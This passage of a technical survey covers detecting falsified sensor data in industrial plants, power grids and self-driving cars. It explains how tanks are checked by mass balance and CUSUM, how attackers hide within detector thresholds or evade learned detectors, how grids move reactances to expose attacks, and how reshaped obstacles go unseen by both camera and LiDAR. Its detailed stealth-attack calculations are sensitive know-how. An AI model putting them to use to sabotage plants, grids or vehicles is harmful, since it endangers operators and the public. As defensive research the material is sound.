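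### A tank with a false level reading

Suppose a pump delivers 2.5 m³/h into a tank with a base area of 1.5 m² and a closed outlet. The level rises by 2.5/1.5 = 1.67 metres an hour, or about 4.6 mm every 10 seconds. A controller stops the pump when the level reading reaches an upper mark.

If the plant measures only the level, an attacker can freeze the reading below the pump's shut-off level, and the pump will keep running. The true level then rises 0.4 metres in 14.4 minutes, which is as fast as the pump's capacity allows. The operator may notice that the reading isn't changing although the pump is supposed to be on, but a broken pump would produce the same reading.

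Flow meters on the inlet and outlet give the operator a better check. If $h_k$ is the true level at step $k$, $A$ the base area, $\Delta t$ the time between steps, and $Q^{\text{in}}_k$ and $Q^{\text{out}}_k$ the flows, conservation of mass requires

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{\Delta t}{A}\left(Q^{\text{in}}_k - Q^{\text{out}}_k\right).$$

The detector compares the change in the reported level $\tilde y$ with the change that the flow meters imply:

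$$r_k = \tilde y_{k+1} - \tilde y_k - \frac{\Delta t}{A}\left(Q^{\text{in}}_k - Q^{\text{out}}_k\right).$$

Let $g_k = h_k - \tilde y_k$ be the gap between the true and reported levels. If the flow meters are honest and there is no noise, the residual is

$$r_k = -(g_{k+1} - g_k).$$

At each 10-second step, an attacker can widen the gap between the reported and true values only by the detector's tolerance without raising an alarm. Freezing a reading creates a mismatch of 4.6 mm in the first step, which a detector with a 2 mm tolerance would catch. An attacker who stays within 2 mm needs at least 200 steps, or about 33 minutes, to create a gap of 0.4 metres.

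The attacker also has to let the reported level rise by at least 2.6 mm per step, which brings it closer to the level at which the controller stops the pump. Suppose filling starts at 0.5 metres, the controller stops the pump at 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. The reported level reaches 0.8 metres after about 19 minutes, when the true level is 1.03 metres, so the tank doesn't overflow. But the attacker can keep the gap between the reported and true levels while the tank drains, then widen it during the next fill.

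The 2 mm tolerance is generous, since over the area of this tank it amounts to 3 litres every 10 seconds, or 43% of the pump's output. The operator can't simply lower it, because waves and sensor noise can move the level reading by a millimetre or two even when nothing is wrong.

### Adding up small mismatches

The operator can instead add up mismatches that are too small to trigger an alarm individually. The usual method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

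$$S_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\; S_k + |r_k| - \delta\right).$$

The operator sets the allowance $\delta$ slightly above the average mismatch in normal operation, so that $S$ keeps returning to zero. The alarm sounds when $S$ exceeds a limit $S_{\max}$. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) explains that this test is more sensitive to small, persistent deviations than one that checks each reading separately. The researchers chose both settings from past residuals.

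An attacker who wants to stay hidden can use up $S_{\max}$ once and then add $\delta$ at each step. After $N$ steps the gap is at most

$$g_N \le S_{\max} + N\delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.5$ mm and $S_{\max} = 5$ mm, an attacker needs 790 steps, or about 2 hours and 12 minutes, to create a gap of 0.4 metres. In a single fill from 0.5 to 0.8 metres, the attacker can create a gap of only about 4 cm.

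This form of CUSUM ignores the direction of each mismatch. Noise goes both ways, but an attacker who wants an overflow always pushes the same way, and a comparison over a longer period uses this difference. In 10 minutes the pump raises the level by 278 mm. A 1% error in the flow meter would account for 2.8 mm of that, and the level reading might be wrong by another 2 mm. The operator could therefore set the tolerance at about 5 mm for the whole 10 minutes, whereas sixty separate tests would allow 120 mm. An attacker would then need more than 13 hours to create a gap of 0.4 metres. The long comparison reacts slowly to a sudden change, so the operator would still need the short tests.

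None of these tests works if the attacker can also falsify the flow meters. If they freeze the level reading and report an inflow of zero, the residual is zero and the true level again rises by 0.4 metres in 14.4 minutes. They could instead report an outflow equal to the inflow.

Additional sensors elsewhere in the plant can expose this false reading. The water in the tank may have come from another tank, whose level is falling. To hide the missing water, the attacker has to falsify that tank's level too, or the flow into it, and keep falsifying connected readings until they reach an unmeasured pipe or the edge of the plant. This may take little effort if one controller handles all those sensors, so the operator gains more by connecting the flow meters and the level sensor to separate controllers.

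### How much damage a hidden attack can do

An adaptive attacker can choose false readings that never trigger the alarm. Every detector's detection rate is then zero by definition, so the rate can't be used to compare detectors. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) compared detectors by the damage a hidden attack could still do, measured as how far it could push a quantity per unit of time. They plotted this against the average time between false alarms.

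Their survey found that the vast majority of earlier work tested each residual separately. In their experiments, CUSUM allowed less damage than these single-step tests at the same false-alarm rate, except when false alarms occurred every few seconds. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) studies the same trade-off mathematically for linear systems with noise.

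Urbina and colleagues tested the tank check in a room-sized water treatment plant. The controller aimed to keep the level between 0.5 and 0.8 metres, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 metres, so the attacker needed a gap of 0.3 metres. The researchers ran 20 hidden attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. With single-step tests, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. CUSUM prevented a spill with a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes.

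That would still be eight or nine false alarms a day for one tank, and a plant may have dozens. The estimate is rough because the researchers recorded only eight hours of normal operation, which would produce about three false alarms at that rate.

Acidity was harder to protect because it changes quickly and nonlinearly. A pump in the test plant adds acid when the pH rises above 7.05 and stops when it falls below 6.95. Water with a pH below 5 damages the plant's membranes and pipes. With a linear model in the detector, an attacker could bring the pH below 5 in less than three minutes without being detected. With the best nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes, but no model could prevent it indefinitely.

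A simple linear model had earlier detected every attack that the researchers tried on the acid system. In one, the pump kept running despite commands to stop, but reported that it had stopped. The single-step test missed this attack, but CUSUM detected it. None of the attacks were designed to avoid the model, so the results are weak evidence that it would detect an adaptive attacker.

Hiding a false command is harder than hiding a false reading, because the attacker has to predict how the process will respond. Urbina and colleagues couldn't test hidden attacks on the real pumps, because switching the pumps on and off fast enough would have damaged them. Instead, they simulated frequency control in a power grid, with an attacker who knew future electricity demand exactly.

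In this simulation, the attacker could keep the frequency away from its 60 Hz target when the grid used a proportional controller, which responds only to the present error. A controller with an integral term also responds to the accumulated error, so its correction kept growing, and the attacker had to reduce the false command to zero to stay hidden. The temporary deviation could still be large, and a sudden change of more than 0.5 Hz can damage generators. The integral term gave no lasting protection against false sensor readings, because the controller then corrected an error that didn't exist. Using several controllers with integral terms on the same grid can also make the grid unstable.

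### Checking readings against related sensors

Engineers can write a tank's mass balance from its dimensions, but a large plant has thousands of signals, and there may be no complete list of how they are related. Urbina and colleagues searched data from a working US water utility with more than 100 controllers and found 4,310 pairs of signals with significant correlations. Modelling a signal together with a closely correlated one limited hidden attacks more than modelling it alone, provided the attacker controlled only one of the two.

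*The Process Matters* (Krotofil, Larsen and Gollmann, 2015) uses relationships of this kind to check what it calls the veracity of data, meaning whether a reading truthfully describes the process. A digital signature can't establish this, because if someone heats a thermometer or changes its signal before the device signs the reading, the device will put a valid signature on a false reading.

A method described in Krotofil's thesis groups related sensors into clusters and calculates each cluster's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its values are. A forged signal with the right average and amount of noise may look normal by itself, but if it doesn't follow the other sensors in its cluster, the cluster's entropy should change. The operator can then also tell roughly where the false reading is.

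The benefit depends on how closely the sensors follow each other. Suppose two readings each have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and their correlation is 0.98. Their difference then has a standard deviation of $0.2\sigma$. If an attacker replaces one reading with an independent signal with the same standard deviation, the standard deviation of the difference rises to $1.41\sigma$, about seven times as high. With a correlation of 0.5, it rises only from $\sigma$ to $1.41\sigma$, which is much harder to notice in a short recording.

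An attacker who controls a whole cluster of correlated sensors can forge signals that stay correlated. Correlations also change when the plant makes a different product or an operator takes a pump out of service. Conservation of mass still holds after such a change, so an operator can rely on it in conditions the recorded data didn't cover, as long as the model includes every pipe in use.

### Detectors that learn how the plant behaves

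A learned detector finds relationships between sensors in recordings of normal operation. Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained models to predict each critical sensor from other sensors and control commands. The detector raises an alarm when

$$|\tilde y_s - f_s(\tilde y_{-s})| > \tau_s,$$

where $\tilde y_s$ is the reported value of sensor $s$, $\tilde y_{-s}$ are the other readings, $f_s$ is the learned model and $\tau_s$ is the threshold.

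An attacker can widen this limit by falsifying the readings that the model uses. Suppose a linear model predicts a pressure from several readings, and adds 5 kPa for every degree on one thermometer. With a threshold of 10 kPa, an attacker who controls only the pressure sensor can change its reading by at most 10 kPa if the prediction was exact. If they also raise the thermometer reading by 20 degrees, the prediction rises by 100 kPa and they can raise the pressure reading by up to 110 kPa. A detector on the thermometer could limit this, but in the experiment only the five critical sensors had detectors.

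Ghafouri and colleagues calculated the largest hidden change that an attacker could make if they knew all the models and could falsify a limited number of sensors. The general problem is NP-hard. For linear models, they used a standard optimisation method. For neural networks, they repeatedly approximated the network linearly around the current readings, took a small step and checked it against the real network.

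The attack was tested on the Tennessee Eastman process, where false sensor readings can push the reactor pressure above its safety limit of 3,000 kPa in about two hours. The neural networks predicted normal readings more accurately than the linear models but allowed larger hidden changes, often much larger. A likely reason is that a neural network can respond steeply to some combinations of readings that rarely occur in normal operation, and the attacker can search for these combinations. Better accuracy on normal data therefore doesn't show that a detector restricts an attacker more.

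The operator can reduce the damage from hidden attacks by adjusting the detectors' thresholds. Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the threshold for the sensor where a hidden attack did the most damage and raised it where an attack did the least. For linear models, this greatly reduced the damage from the worst hidden attack without increasing the total number of false alarms. They aimed for one false alarm an hour across all detectors, which would be a heavy burden on a real control room.

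Erba and colleagues attacked autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to reproduce normal readings. An autoencoder reproduces unusual readings less accurately, so a large error suggests an attack. For $n$ sensors with errors $d_i$, the detector raises an alarm when the average squared error exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2 > \theta.$$

Averaging the squared errors across all sensors makes it easier to hide a large error at one of them. With 82 sensors and an alarm threshold of $\theta$, a single error can reach about nine times $\sqrt{\theta}$ without an alarm if the network reproduces all the other readings perfectly. Testing each conservation law separately prevents accurate readings elsewhere from offsetting a large mismatch at one tank.

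The researchers tried three ways to hide attacks on water systems:

- A replay attacker copied readings recorded at the same time on an earlier day. This worked badly unless the attacker could change at least 95% of the readings.
- An attacker who knew the detector repeatedly found the reading with the largest error and tried other values within its normal range.
- An attacker who didn't know the detector recorded normal traffic, trained their own autoencoder and used it to make the readings look normal. It took only milliseconds and also worked against two other types of neural network.

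In one test on data from a real water distribution testbed, an attacker who changed 4 of 82 sensors reduced the share of attack data that the detector caught from 68% to 12%. The attacker could choose favourable sensors in some tests, but in others had only those connected to one controller. As in a power grid, a detector may resist an attacker with random access much better than one who can choose which sensors to change. The experiment measured how well the attacker hid existing anomalies, not how much physical damage they could do while hidden.

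Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, tried to improve detection by training on altered attack data. They used recordings from a water treatment testbed with 51 sensors and actuators. With JSMA, an algorithm originally designed for images, they found and changed the values that most affected a classifier's decision. They added 112,480 of these altered records to 410,400 normal ones and trained three classifiers based on decision trees.

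The reported accuracy on the original attack recordings was 95%, but 88% of those records were normal. A classifier that never raised an alarm would score 88%, as one of the three tested did. The best classifier raised no false alarms but still missed about 37% of the attack records. The test was also easier than it appears because the researchers made the training samples by altering records from the same attacks.

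JSMA as they used it doesn't check whether the altered values are physically possible. It could change a tank's level without changing the flows, or set a pump to a value between on and off. Erba and colleagues avoided some of these errors by rounding pump states to on or off and setting the speed of a stopped pump to zero. A classifier trained on impossible readings may learn to recognise them by their impossibility, and a competent attacker would avoid such readings.

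None of these learned detectors is certain to enforce a conservation law. Ghafouri and colleagues' models used only current values, so they couldn't represent the tank equation, which relates the flows to the *change* in level. Mustafa and colleagues' classifiers also processed each record separately. An autoencoder that takes several past readings could learn the equation, but it is trained to minimise average error, whether or not the readings conserve mass. An operator who knows the equation can check the readings against it directly and use a learned detector for relationships that are harder to write down.

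### Physical limits that don't need a detector

Engineers can also design the plant so that false data can't cause the worst accidents. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, promotes this approach as cyber-informed engineering. Engineers begin with the most serious consequences an attacker could cause through the plant's computers, then look for physical design changes that would prevent or limit them. These changes are cheapest to make before construction.

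For the tank and the acid pump, the options include:

| Design choice | What it limits | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow pipe | The highest possible level | Space, and somewhere safe for the liquid to go | Blockage, or a later pump that exceeds the pipe's capacity |
| Float switch wired into the pump's power supply | How long the pump can run after the tank is full | Wiring, regular tests and unwanted stops | A stuck float, or a worker who bypasses the switch |
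| Smaller pump | How fast the level can rise | Slower refilling | A second pump that the attacker can also start |
| Small acid tank, refilled by hand | The total amount of acid the attacker can add | Labour, and less reserve | A worker who refills it because of a false reading |

With a pump that delivers 1 m³/h, the level would take 36 minutes to rise by 0.4 metres. But a normal refill from 0.5 to 0.8 metres would take 27 minutes instead of 10.8, and the plant might run short when demand is high. A wider tank would also slow the rise without reducing the flow, though it costs more and a leak could release more liquid.

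A cut-off protects the plant only if the attacker can't change it over the network used for the attack. A float switch that breaks the pump's circuit works without the level reading or the controller, whereas a cut-off programmed into that controller would fail with it. A separate safety computer is better, but the attacker may be able to reach it too. In 2017, attackers installed malware, later called Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

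Mechanical devices such as float switches can fail without anyone noticing, because they may sit idle for years. Suppose a switch gets stuck once every 50 years on average, and a worker tests it once a year. A fault then lasts half a year on average, so the switch is out of order about 1% of the time. With a test every five years, this rises to about 5%. A second switch adds protection only if the same dirt or corrosion doesn't stop both.

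An attacker can also trigger a cut-off deliberately. Stopping the inlet pump prevents an overflow, but a pump further along the process may then run dry. Stopping a reactor's cooling pump could be more dangerous than letting it run. In a power grid, protective equipment disconnects lines or generators when the frequency moves too far, and an attacker who triggers this disconnection can black out part of the grid. Engineers therefore have to decide which state is safe for the whole plant before they install a cut-off for one part of it.

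Physical limits also leave the attacker free to interfere within the normal range. The operator can't set a cut-off so tightly that it stops ordinary production, and Krotofil notes that even small departures from the best operating conditions can reduce a plant's profit. An attacker could waste chemicals or spoil a product for months without reaching any cut-off, so the operator would still need a detector.

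## Changing the physical system to expose false data

The hidden attacks on power grids described earlier add $a = Hc$ to the readings, so they depend on the measurement matrix $H$. The operator can change the grid so that $H$ becomes $H'$, and false data calculated from $H$ may then no longer fit. This is a moving target defence, a deliberate change to a system's physical parameters or its detector that puts the attacker's knowledge out of date.

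The usual tools are D-FACTS (distributed flexible AC transmission system) devices, which are small enough to hang from a power line. They change the line's reactance, which is its opposition to alternating current. Operators normally use them to steer power away from overloaded lines. In the DC model, a line's susceptance is one divided by its reactance.

The defence works as follows:

1. The operator chooses some lines and new reactances, and sends the settings to the devices over an encrypted channel.
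2. Power redistributes itself across the grid, and the meters report the new flows.
3. The control centre replaces $H$ with $H'$ in its state estimate and residual test.
4. An attacker who still relies on the old matrix adds $Hc$, which may now increase the residual.
5. The operator changes the settings again before the attacker can learn $H'$.

Xu, Jaimoukh and Teng (2021), in *Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids*, say the devices can typically change a reactance by at most 20% to 50%. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks*, allow changes of up to 20%. They cite earlier work on the 14-bus test grid in which nearly 10,000 combinations of changes within this limit kept power losses within 1%.

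### One changed line in the three-bus grid

In the three-bus grid, all lines had susceptance 1, and the first and third flow readings had to add up to the second. Suppose the operator raises the first line's susceptance to 1.2, which means cutting its reactance by about 17%. The measurement matrix becomes

$$H' = \begin{pmatrix} -1.2 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Dividing a flow by the line's susceptance gives the difference in angle, so the readings must now satisfy

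$$\frac{z_1}{1.2} + z_3 = z_2.$$

The false vector $(-1, 0, 1)$, which shifts the angle at bus 2, passed the old test because its first and third entries cancel. Under the new rule they leave a mismatch of $1 - 1/1.2$, or about 0.17, so the attack now adds to the residual. But the false vector $(0, -1, -1)$, which shifts the angle at bus 3, still passes because it involves only the two lines that the operator did not change.

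The operator could also change the third line's susceptance. If it rises to 1.2 as well, $(-1, 0, 1)$ fits again, because both lines at bus 2 have changed by the same ratio. If it falls to 0.9, neither vector fits, but old attacks still fit if the false change at bus 3 is exactly 2.5 times the change at bus 2. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker would need to know the new settings to find this ratio, so the remaining attacks may not matter much in practice.

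An attack that no longer fits can still escape detection if the meters are noisy. With $W$ the matrix of meter weights and $e$ the measurement error, the residual after the change is

$$r' = S'(Hc + e), \qquad S' = I - H'(H'^T W H')^{-1}H'^T W.$$

$S'$ removes any part of the false data that some state of the new grid could produce. In the three-bus grid with only the first line changed, a false shift of 0.1 at bus 2 leaves a residual of length about 0.01. If each meter has a standard error of 0.01 and the operator accepts a 5% false alarm rate, the alarm sounds in only about 17% of checks during the attack. Raising the first line's susceptance to 1.5 instead of 1.2 increases this to about 57%.

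Xu and colleagues point out that false data can't add more to the residual than its own size, however the operator changes the lines. Small attacks are therefore hard to detect with any line settings, though they also distort the estimate less.

### When every old attack shows up

An old attack $a = Hc$ passes the new test exactly when $Hc = H'c'$ for some $c'$. The attacks that survive are therefore the vectors that lie in the column spaces of both $H$ and $H'$. Each space has dimension $n$, the number of unknown angles, so the survivors form a space of dimension

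$$2n - \operatorname{rank}\,[\,H \;\; H'\,].$$

The change exposes every old attack if and only if the two spaces share only the zero vector, which means that the combined matrix has rank $2n$. This matrix has one row per meter, so the operator needs at least twice as many measurements as states to reach that rank. The three-bus grid has two unknown angles and only three flow meters, so at least one family of attacks survives there whatever the operator does.

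Extra meters don't necessarily help. If the operator adds the meter for the power that bus 2 injects, the grid has four meters, twice the number of states. But an injection is a sum of line flows, so the new reading adds no independent check. The vector that shifts the angle at bus 3 becomes $(0, -1, -1, -1)$, and it fits the grid both before and after the change to the first line.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the grid also needs at least $2n$ lines, because the rank can't exceed the number of lines, however many meters there are. Only three of 41 test grids supplied with MATPOWER, a standard simulation program, have that many. The 14-bus grid has 20 lines and 13 unknown angles, so at least $26 - 20 = 6$ dimensions of attacks remain even if the operator changes every line.

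A bus with only one line is always vulnerable. Changing that line multiplies the bus's whole column of $H$ by a constant, so the old false data still fits and only the size of the resulting error changes. In simulations on the 14-bus grid, attacks on such a bus triggered the alarm about 5% of the time, the same as the false-alarm rate. On a 30-bus grid, an attacker could double the apparent demand at such a bus, which raised generating costs by 1.85%. The operator would have to protect a meter there instead. Xu and colleagues cite work that combines the two defences.

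### Where the devices have to go

To expose every old attack, the operator also has to change at least $n$ lines, and the changed lines must connect all the buses. This is because subtracting $H$ from $H'$ doesn't alter the rank of the combined matrix, and each changed line adds at most one to the rank of the difference. Protecting $n$ meters would also block these attacks, without changing the grid.

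If the operator changes exactly $n$ lines, the unchanged lines must also connect all the buses. Zhang and colleagues give an example with four buses and a line between every pair. Changing lines 1–2, 1–3 and 2–4 exposes every old attack, and the other three lines also connect all four buses.

With fewer devices, their placement determines which attacks still go undetected. If none of the lines at a bus has changed, an attacker can falsify that bus's angle as before, without knowing the new settings. Zhang and colleagues simulated changes to four lines on the 14-bus grid. The residual test almost never caught attacks limited to buses with no changed lines. It caught more than 84% of attacks that also involved buses on the changed lines when there was no measurement noise, and more than 60% when there was.

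A proposed greedy placement method first adds devices that reduce the dimension of the surviving attacks, then uses any that remain to reach new buses. With ten devices on the 14-bus grid, the surviving attacks had six dimensions and the changed lines touched 13 buses. Putting the devices on the first ten lines in the grid's numbering left eight dimensions and touched only eight buses. The size of each change hardly affects the dimension, so the operator can choose the lines first and the settings later.

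The operator can also change different lines at different times. In the three-bus grid, changing the first line exposes the attack on bus 2 but not the one on bus 3. Restoring the first line and raising the second line's susceptance to 1.2 exposes the attack on bus 3 but hides the one on bus 2 again. At least one of the two changes exposes any fixed attack, although the grid has too few lines to expose every attack at once. An attacker who needs only a few minutes of false readings could still succeed between changes.

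Dimensions give little information about the effect of noise, so Xu and colleagues measure the separation of the two column spaces by the smallest angle between them. This angle is zero if the spaces share a direction, and a larger angle guarantees a larger residual for the attack that is hardest to detect. On a grid where some attacks stay hidden under every setting, the smallest angle is always zero, so they maximise the smallest nonzero angle.

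### Adding a changing pool of detectors

Large changes to reactance cost money because they move the grid away from its cheapest operating point. In *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) try to make smaller changes sufficient by also changing a learned detector.

The attacker knows the old matrix $H$ and all the parameters of a neural network that the operator has trained to recognise hidden attacks. The attacker starts with false data $Hc$ and looks for the smallest adjustment $\delta_c$ that makes the network classify the readings as normal. The adjusted false data, $H(c + \delta_c)$, is still in the column space of $H$, so it also passes the old residual test. Changing the grid can therefore expose it, like any other attack built from the old matrix.

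The operator copies the network ten times, changes each copy's weights at random by up to 10%, and retrains the copies on attacks of different sizes. Some copies also get adversarial training. The ten copies then vote on each set of readings, and the operator regularly replaces the whole pool. False data designed to evade the original network may also evade some of the copies, but it is less likely to evade most of them.

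Chen and colleagues simulated grids with 14, 30 and 118 buses. On the 14-bus grid, with devices on seven lines, they compared these combinations:

| Defence | Adversarial attacks detected | Time to prepare the detectors | Increase in generating cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of ten, six with adversarial training | 94.2% | 3,832 s | None |
| Large reactance change, residual test only | Over 99% | None | 1.6% |
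| Large reactance change, one retrained network | Over 99% | 19 s | 1.6% |
| Slightly smaller change, pool of ten | Over 99% | 1,092 s | 0.96% |
| Small change, pool of ten, one with adversarial training | Over 99% | 1,551 s | 0.1% |

With only the residual test, the small change detected 9% of the attacks, and 5% or less on the two larger grids. A large change needed no neural network. The pool's main contribution is therefore to make a small change sufficient, which cuts the extra generating cost from 1.6% to 0.1%. The pool takes computing time to prepare, but the operator can prepare the next one while the current one is in use.

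The comparison with other defences is less fair because the attackers had different knowledge. Four static defences, including adversarial training of a single network, detected none of the adversarial attacks, but in those tests the attacker kept probing the latest version of the defence. The attacker who faced the pool knew only the old network and the old grid. The results therefore show that an attacker with current knowledge can defeat a fixed network, but not how the pool would perform against an attacker who had obtained its current parameters.

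The attacks in these tests were spread at random over up to half of the grid's angles. An attacker who chose the one bus on the 14-bus grid that has a single line would pass the residual test after any change, and would have to deceive only the neural networks. For the same reason, the two column spaces always share some directions on this grid, so the smallest angle between them is zero, not the 0.15 or 0.4 (depending on the setting) that Chen and colleagues report.

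### Attackers who learn the new grid

Changing the grid helps only until the attacker learns $H'$, and *ConAML* showed earlier that an attacker can learn such relations by watching the readings. Every normal set of readings lies in the column space of $H'$. Without noise, $n$ independent sets determine that space, so the attacker doesn't need to know any reactances. On the 118-bus grid this would take 117 sets. If the meters reported once a minute and demand varied enough between reports, the attacker would need about two hours, or longer with noise.

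*Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that changing the reactances every few hours should be enough, based on studies of how quickly attackers can learn. Zhang and colleagues likewise assume that learning takes hours or days.

That may be too optimistic if the attacker knows the old grid and where the devices are. In the three-bus grid, if the first line's susceptance rises to 1.2 and demand stays the same, the flows change from 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.106, 0.294 and 0.206. The attacker knows that the second and third lines haven't changed, so they can calculate the angle difference across the first line as $0.294 - 0.206 = 0.088$. Dividing 0.106 by 0.088 gives the new susceptance, 1.2, from one set of readings. If each meter has a standard error of 0.01, an estimate from one set would be off by about 19%, and the attacker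 would have to average around 90 sets to reduce this to 2%.

The same method works on any grid where the unchanged lines connect all the buses and the attacker can read the flow meters on those lines. If an operator uses the minimum number of devices needed to expose every old attack, the lines left unchanged always connect all the buses. The operator could block this method by putting devices on more lines, at extra cost.

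Predictable changes are another weakness. An optimisation program tends to choose nearly the same settings whenever demand is similar, so an attacker can combine readings from many days. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (Xiao and Weng, preprint, October 2026) therefore proposes generating several different plans for each situation and letting the operator choose one at random.

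They use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise step by step into something that resembles their training data. One model selects the lines, a second sets the size of each change and a third refines the settings together. The training data were 70,000 plans, found by running an existing optimisation method from random starting points, and the training gave more weight to plans that exposed attacks well at low cost. The results against an attacker who used the old grid model were:

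| | 118-bus, existing method | 118-bus, new method | 300-bus, existing method | 300-bus, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 95.7% | 98.5% | 94.1% | 97.3% |
| Extra generating cost per hour | $5,300 | $1,700 | $18,600 | $5,400 |
| Time to compute a plan | 19.5 s | 0.59 s | 96.4 s | 1.43 s |
| Plans with a workable power flow | 97.7% | 94.3% | 95.0% | 91.8% |

The operator has to check each plan before using it because 6% to 8% of the new plans had no workable power flow. Having several plans also helps when some devices are busy with other work. With about 20% of the devices unavailable on the 118-bus grid, at least one of the five plans was usable in about 80% of cases, compared with about 25% for the existing method's single plan.

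Xiao and Weng then tested an adaptive attacker who collected readings from the changed grids, trained an autoencoder on them and used it to construct false data. Detection fell as the attacker collected more readings. It fell fastest with the existing method, more slowly when the operator always used the best of the five new plans, and slowest when the operator picked one of the five at random. This supports varying the plans, although doing so delays the attacker without stopping them.

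The autoencoder in this test learned from a mix of readings taken under many different settings. An attacker who first sorted the readings by setting might do better, because they could learn each setting separately and wait for it to return. Xiao and Weng leave attackers who recognise recurring settings to future work.

Their detection rates also depend on the attacks shifting the state at every bus. The 118-bus grid had devices on 37 lines, which touch at most 74 buses, so at least 44 buses have no changed line. In the linear model, an attacker who falsified the angle at one of those buses would go undetected under every plan.

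### Changes that the attacker can see

An attacker who notices the change can stop, learn the new settings and attack later. The change may be easy to notice. In the three-bus example, applying the old rule to the new flows gives $0.106 + 0.206 = 0.312$, but the second meter shows 0.294. Lakshminarayana and colleagues describe attackers who inject false data only after confirming that their model is current.

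In hidden variants, the operator chooses settings that keep the flows the same. In the three-bus grid, the operator can raise the first line's susceptance to 1.2 and lower the third line's to about 0.92. The flows remain 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, so an attacker who watches them sees nothing unusual. The simple false vectors for bus 2 and bus 3 now both leave a residual.

A perfectly hidden change, however, can never expose every attack. If the flows stay the same, the true readings $z$ lie in the column spaces of both $H$ and $H'$, and so does every multiple of $z$. An attacker can therefore multiply all the readings by 1.2, to 0.12, 0.36 and 0.24, and they still fit the new grid. The control centre would believe that demand everywhere was 20% higher. Lakshminarayana and colleagues report the same limitation.

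The change also stays hidden only while the pattern of flows stays the same. When demand shifts, the readings stop matching the old rule and the attacker can notice. The survey describes one proposed remedy, protecting some of the meters as well, and a looser variant that keeps flows unchanged only on lines whose reactance was not altered.

Operators can also vary which meters the state estimate uses. This helps against an attacker who has falsified only the meters in one subset. It doesn't expose a complete attack $a = Hc$, because false readings that are consistent across all the meters are also consistent in any subset.

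### Operating cost and field evidence

Keeping the grid in a changed state all the time would cost about $15 million a year at the extra $1,700 an hour from the 118-bus simulation. The operator can reduce this cost by changing the reactances only to check an alarm from a learned detector. The new readings fit $H'$ if the alarm was false, but the residual should grow if someone is adding false data designed before the change. Lakshminarayana and colleagues report that this scheme produced fewer false alarms and needed fewer changes. However, it could lead an operator to dismiss a correct alarm, because an attack that doesn't raise the residual after the change looks the same as no attack.

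The devices themselves may cost little extra if the operator already has them. But operators normally place them to reduce losses or relieve overloaded lines, so they may not be on the lines where they would expose the most attacks. Buying devices for security alone weakens the argument that this defence is cheaper than protecting meters. Changing reactance also does less in microgrids, which are small local networks, because resistance makes up more of each line's total opposition to current. Researchers working on microgrids have tried changing the control settings of power converters instead.

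The evidence for these defences comes almost entirely from simulations, including those by Chen and colleagues and by Xiao and Weng. In 2024 Lakshminarayana and colleagues wrote that real-world demonstrations were still lacking, and that researchers had not adequately studied how sudden changes in reactance affect voltage and frequency, how much they wear out the devices, or whether grid operators would accept them. A field trial could begin by changing the reactances on a working grid, without any attack, and counting how often the residual test raises a false alarm because the devices didn't produce exactly the reactance the operator requested.

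## When the physical constraint disappears

The defences described so far work when an attacker can't falsify one reading without contradicting another. An attacker can avoid the contradiction by changing the scene the sensors measure, by sending matching false signals to several sensors, or by altering the data after the sensors produce it. Most of the experiments below concern self-driving cars.

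### Objects that mislead working sensors

If someone stands a shop mannequin at the side of a road, a car's camera and LiDAR both correctly report an object shaped like a person, so a consistency check finds nothing wrong. An attacker can also build a real obstacle that neither sensor's software recognises.

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues designed obstacles of this kind. A sticker changes an object's colour but hardly affects LiDAR, whereas a change of shape affects both the camera image and the LiDAR points. The researchers took computer models of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car big enough for a child to sit in, and adjusted their surfaces, by about 3.4 cm on average, until the detection networks missed them. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the whole perception system.

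The networks came from Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, which process camera and LiDAR data separately and combine the results using fixed rules. The researchers inserted each object into 100 recorded scenes, 7 metres ahead of the car, roughly the braking distance at 40 km/h. They counted an attack as successful only if both networks missed the object, so no rule for combining the two results could have detected it. The cone and the bench went undetected in every scene, and the toy car in 91% to 97% of them, depending on the networks. Random changes of a similar size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes.

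Three further tests went beyond inserting objects into recordings:

| Test | Sensors | With the ordinary object | With the altered object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size cube, 75 cm wide, on a real road | LiDAR only | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Missed in 107 of 108 frames |
| Cone at about one seventh of full size, on a printed road | Camera and LiDAR | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Missed at 18 of 20 positions |
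| Apollo driving at 30 km/h in a simulator | Simulated camera and LiDAR | No crashes in 100 runs | 100 crashes in 100 runs |

The team lost access to its test vehicle, so it never tested both sensors at full size. The 20 positions in the miniature test all corresponded to distances of 3 to 3.5 metres from the car, so that test doesn't show whether the printed cone would stay undetected throughout the car's approach.

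The simulated crashes are stronger evidence than the single-frame results. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested representative earlier object-hiding attacks on a complete driving system. None caused a collision or a traffic violation until the researchers redesigned them.

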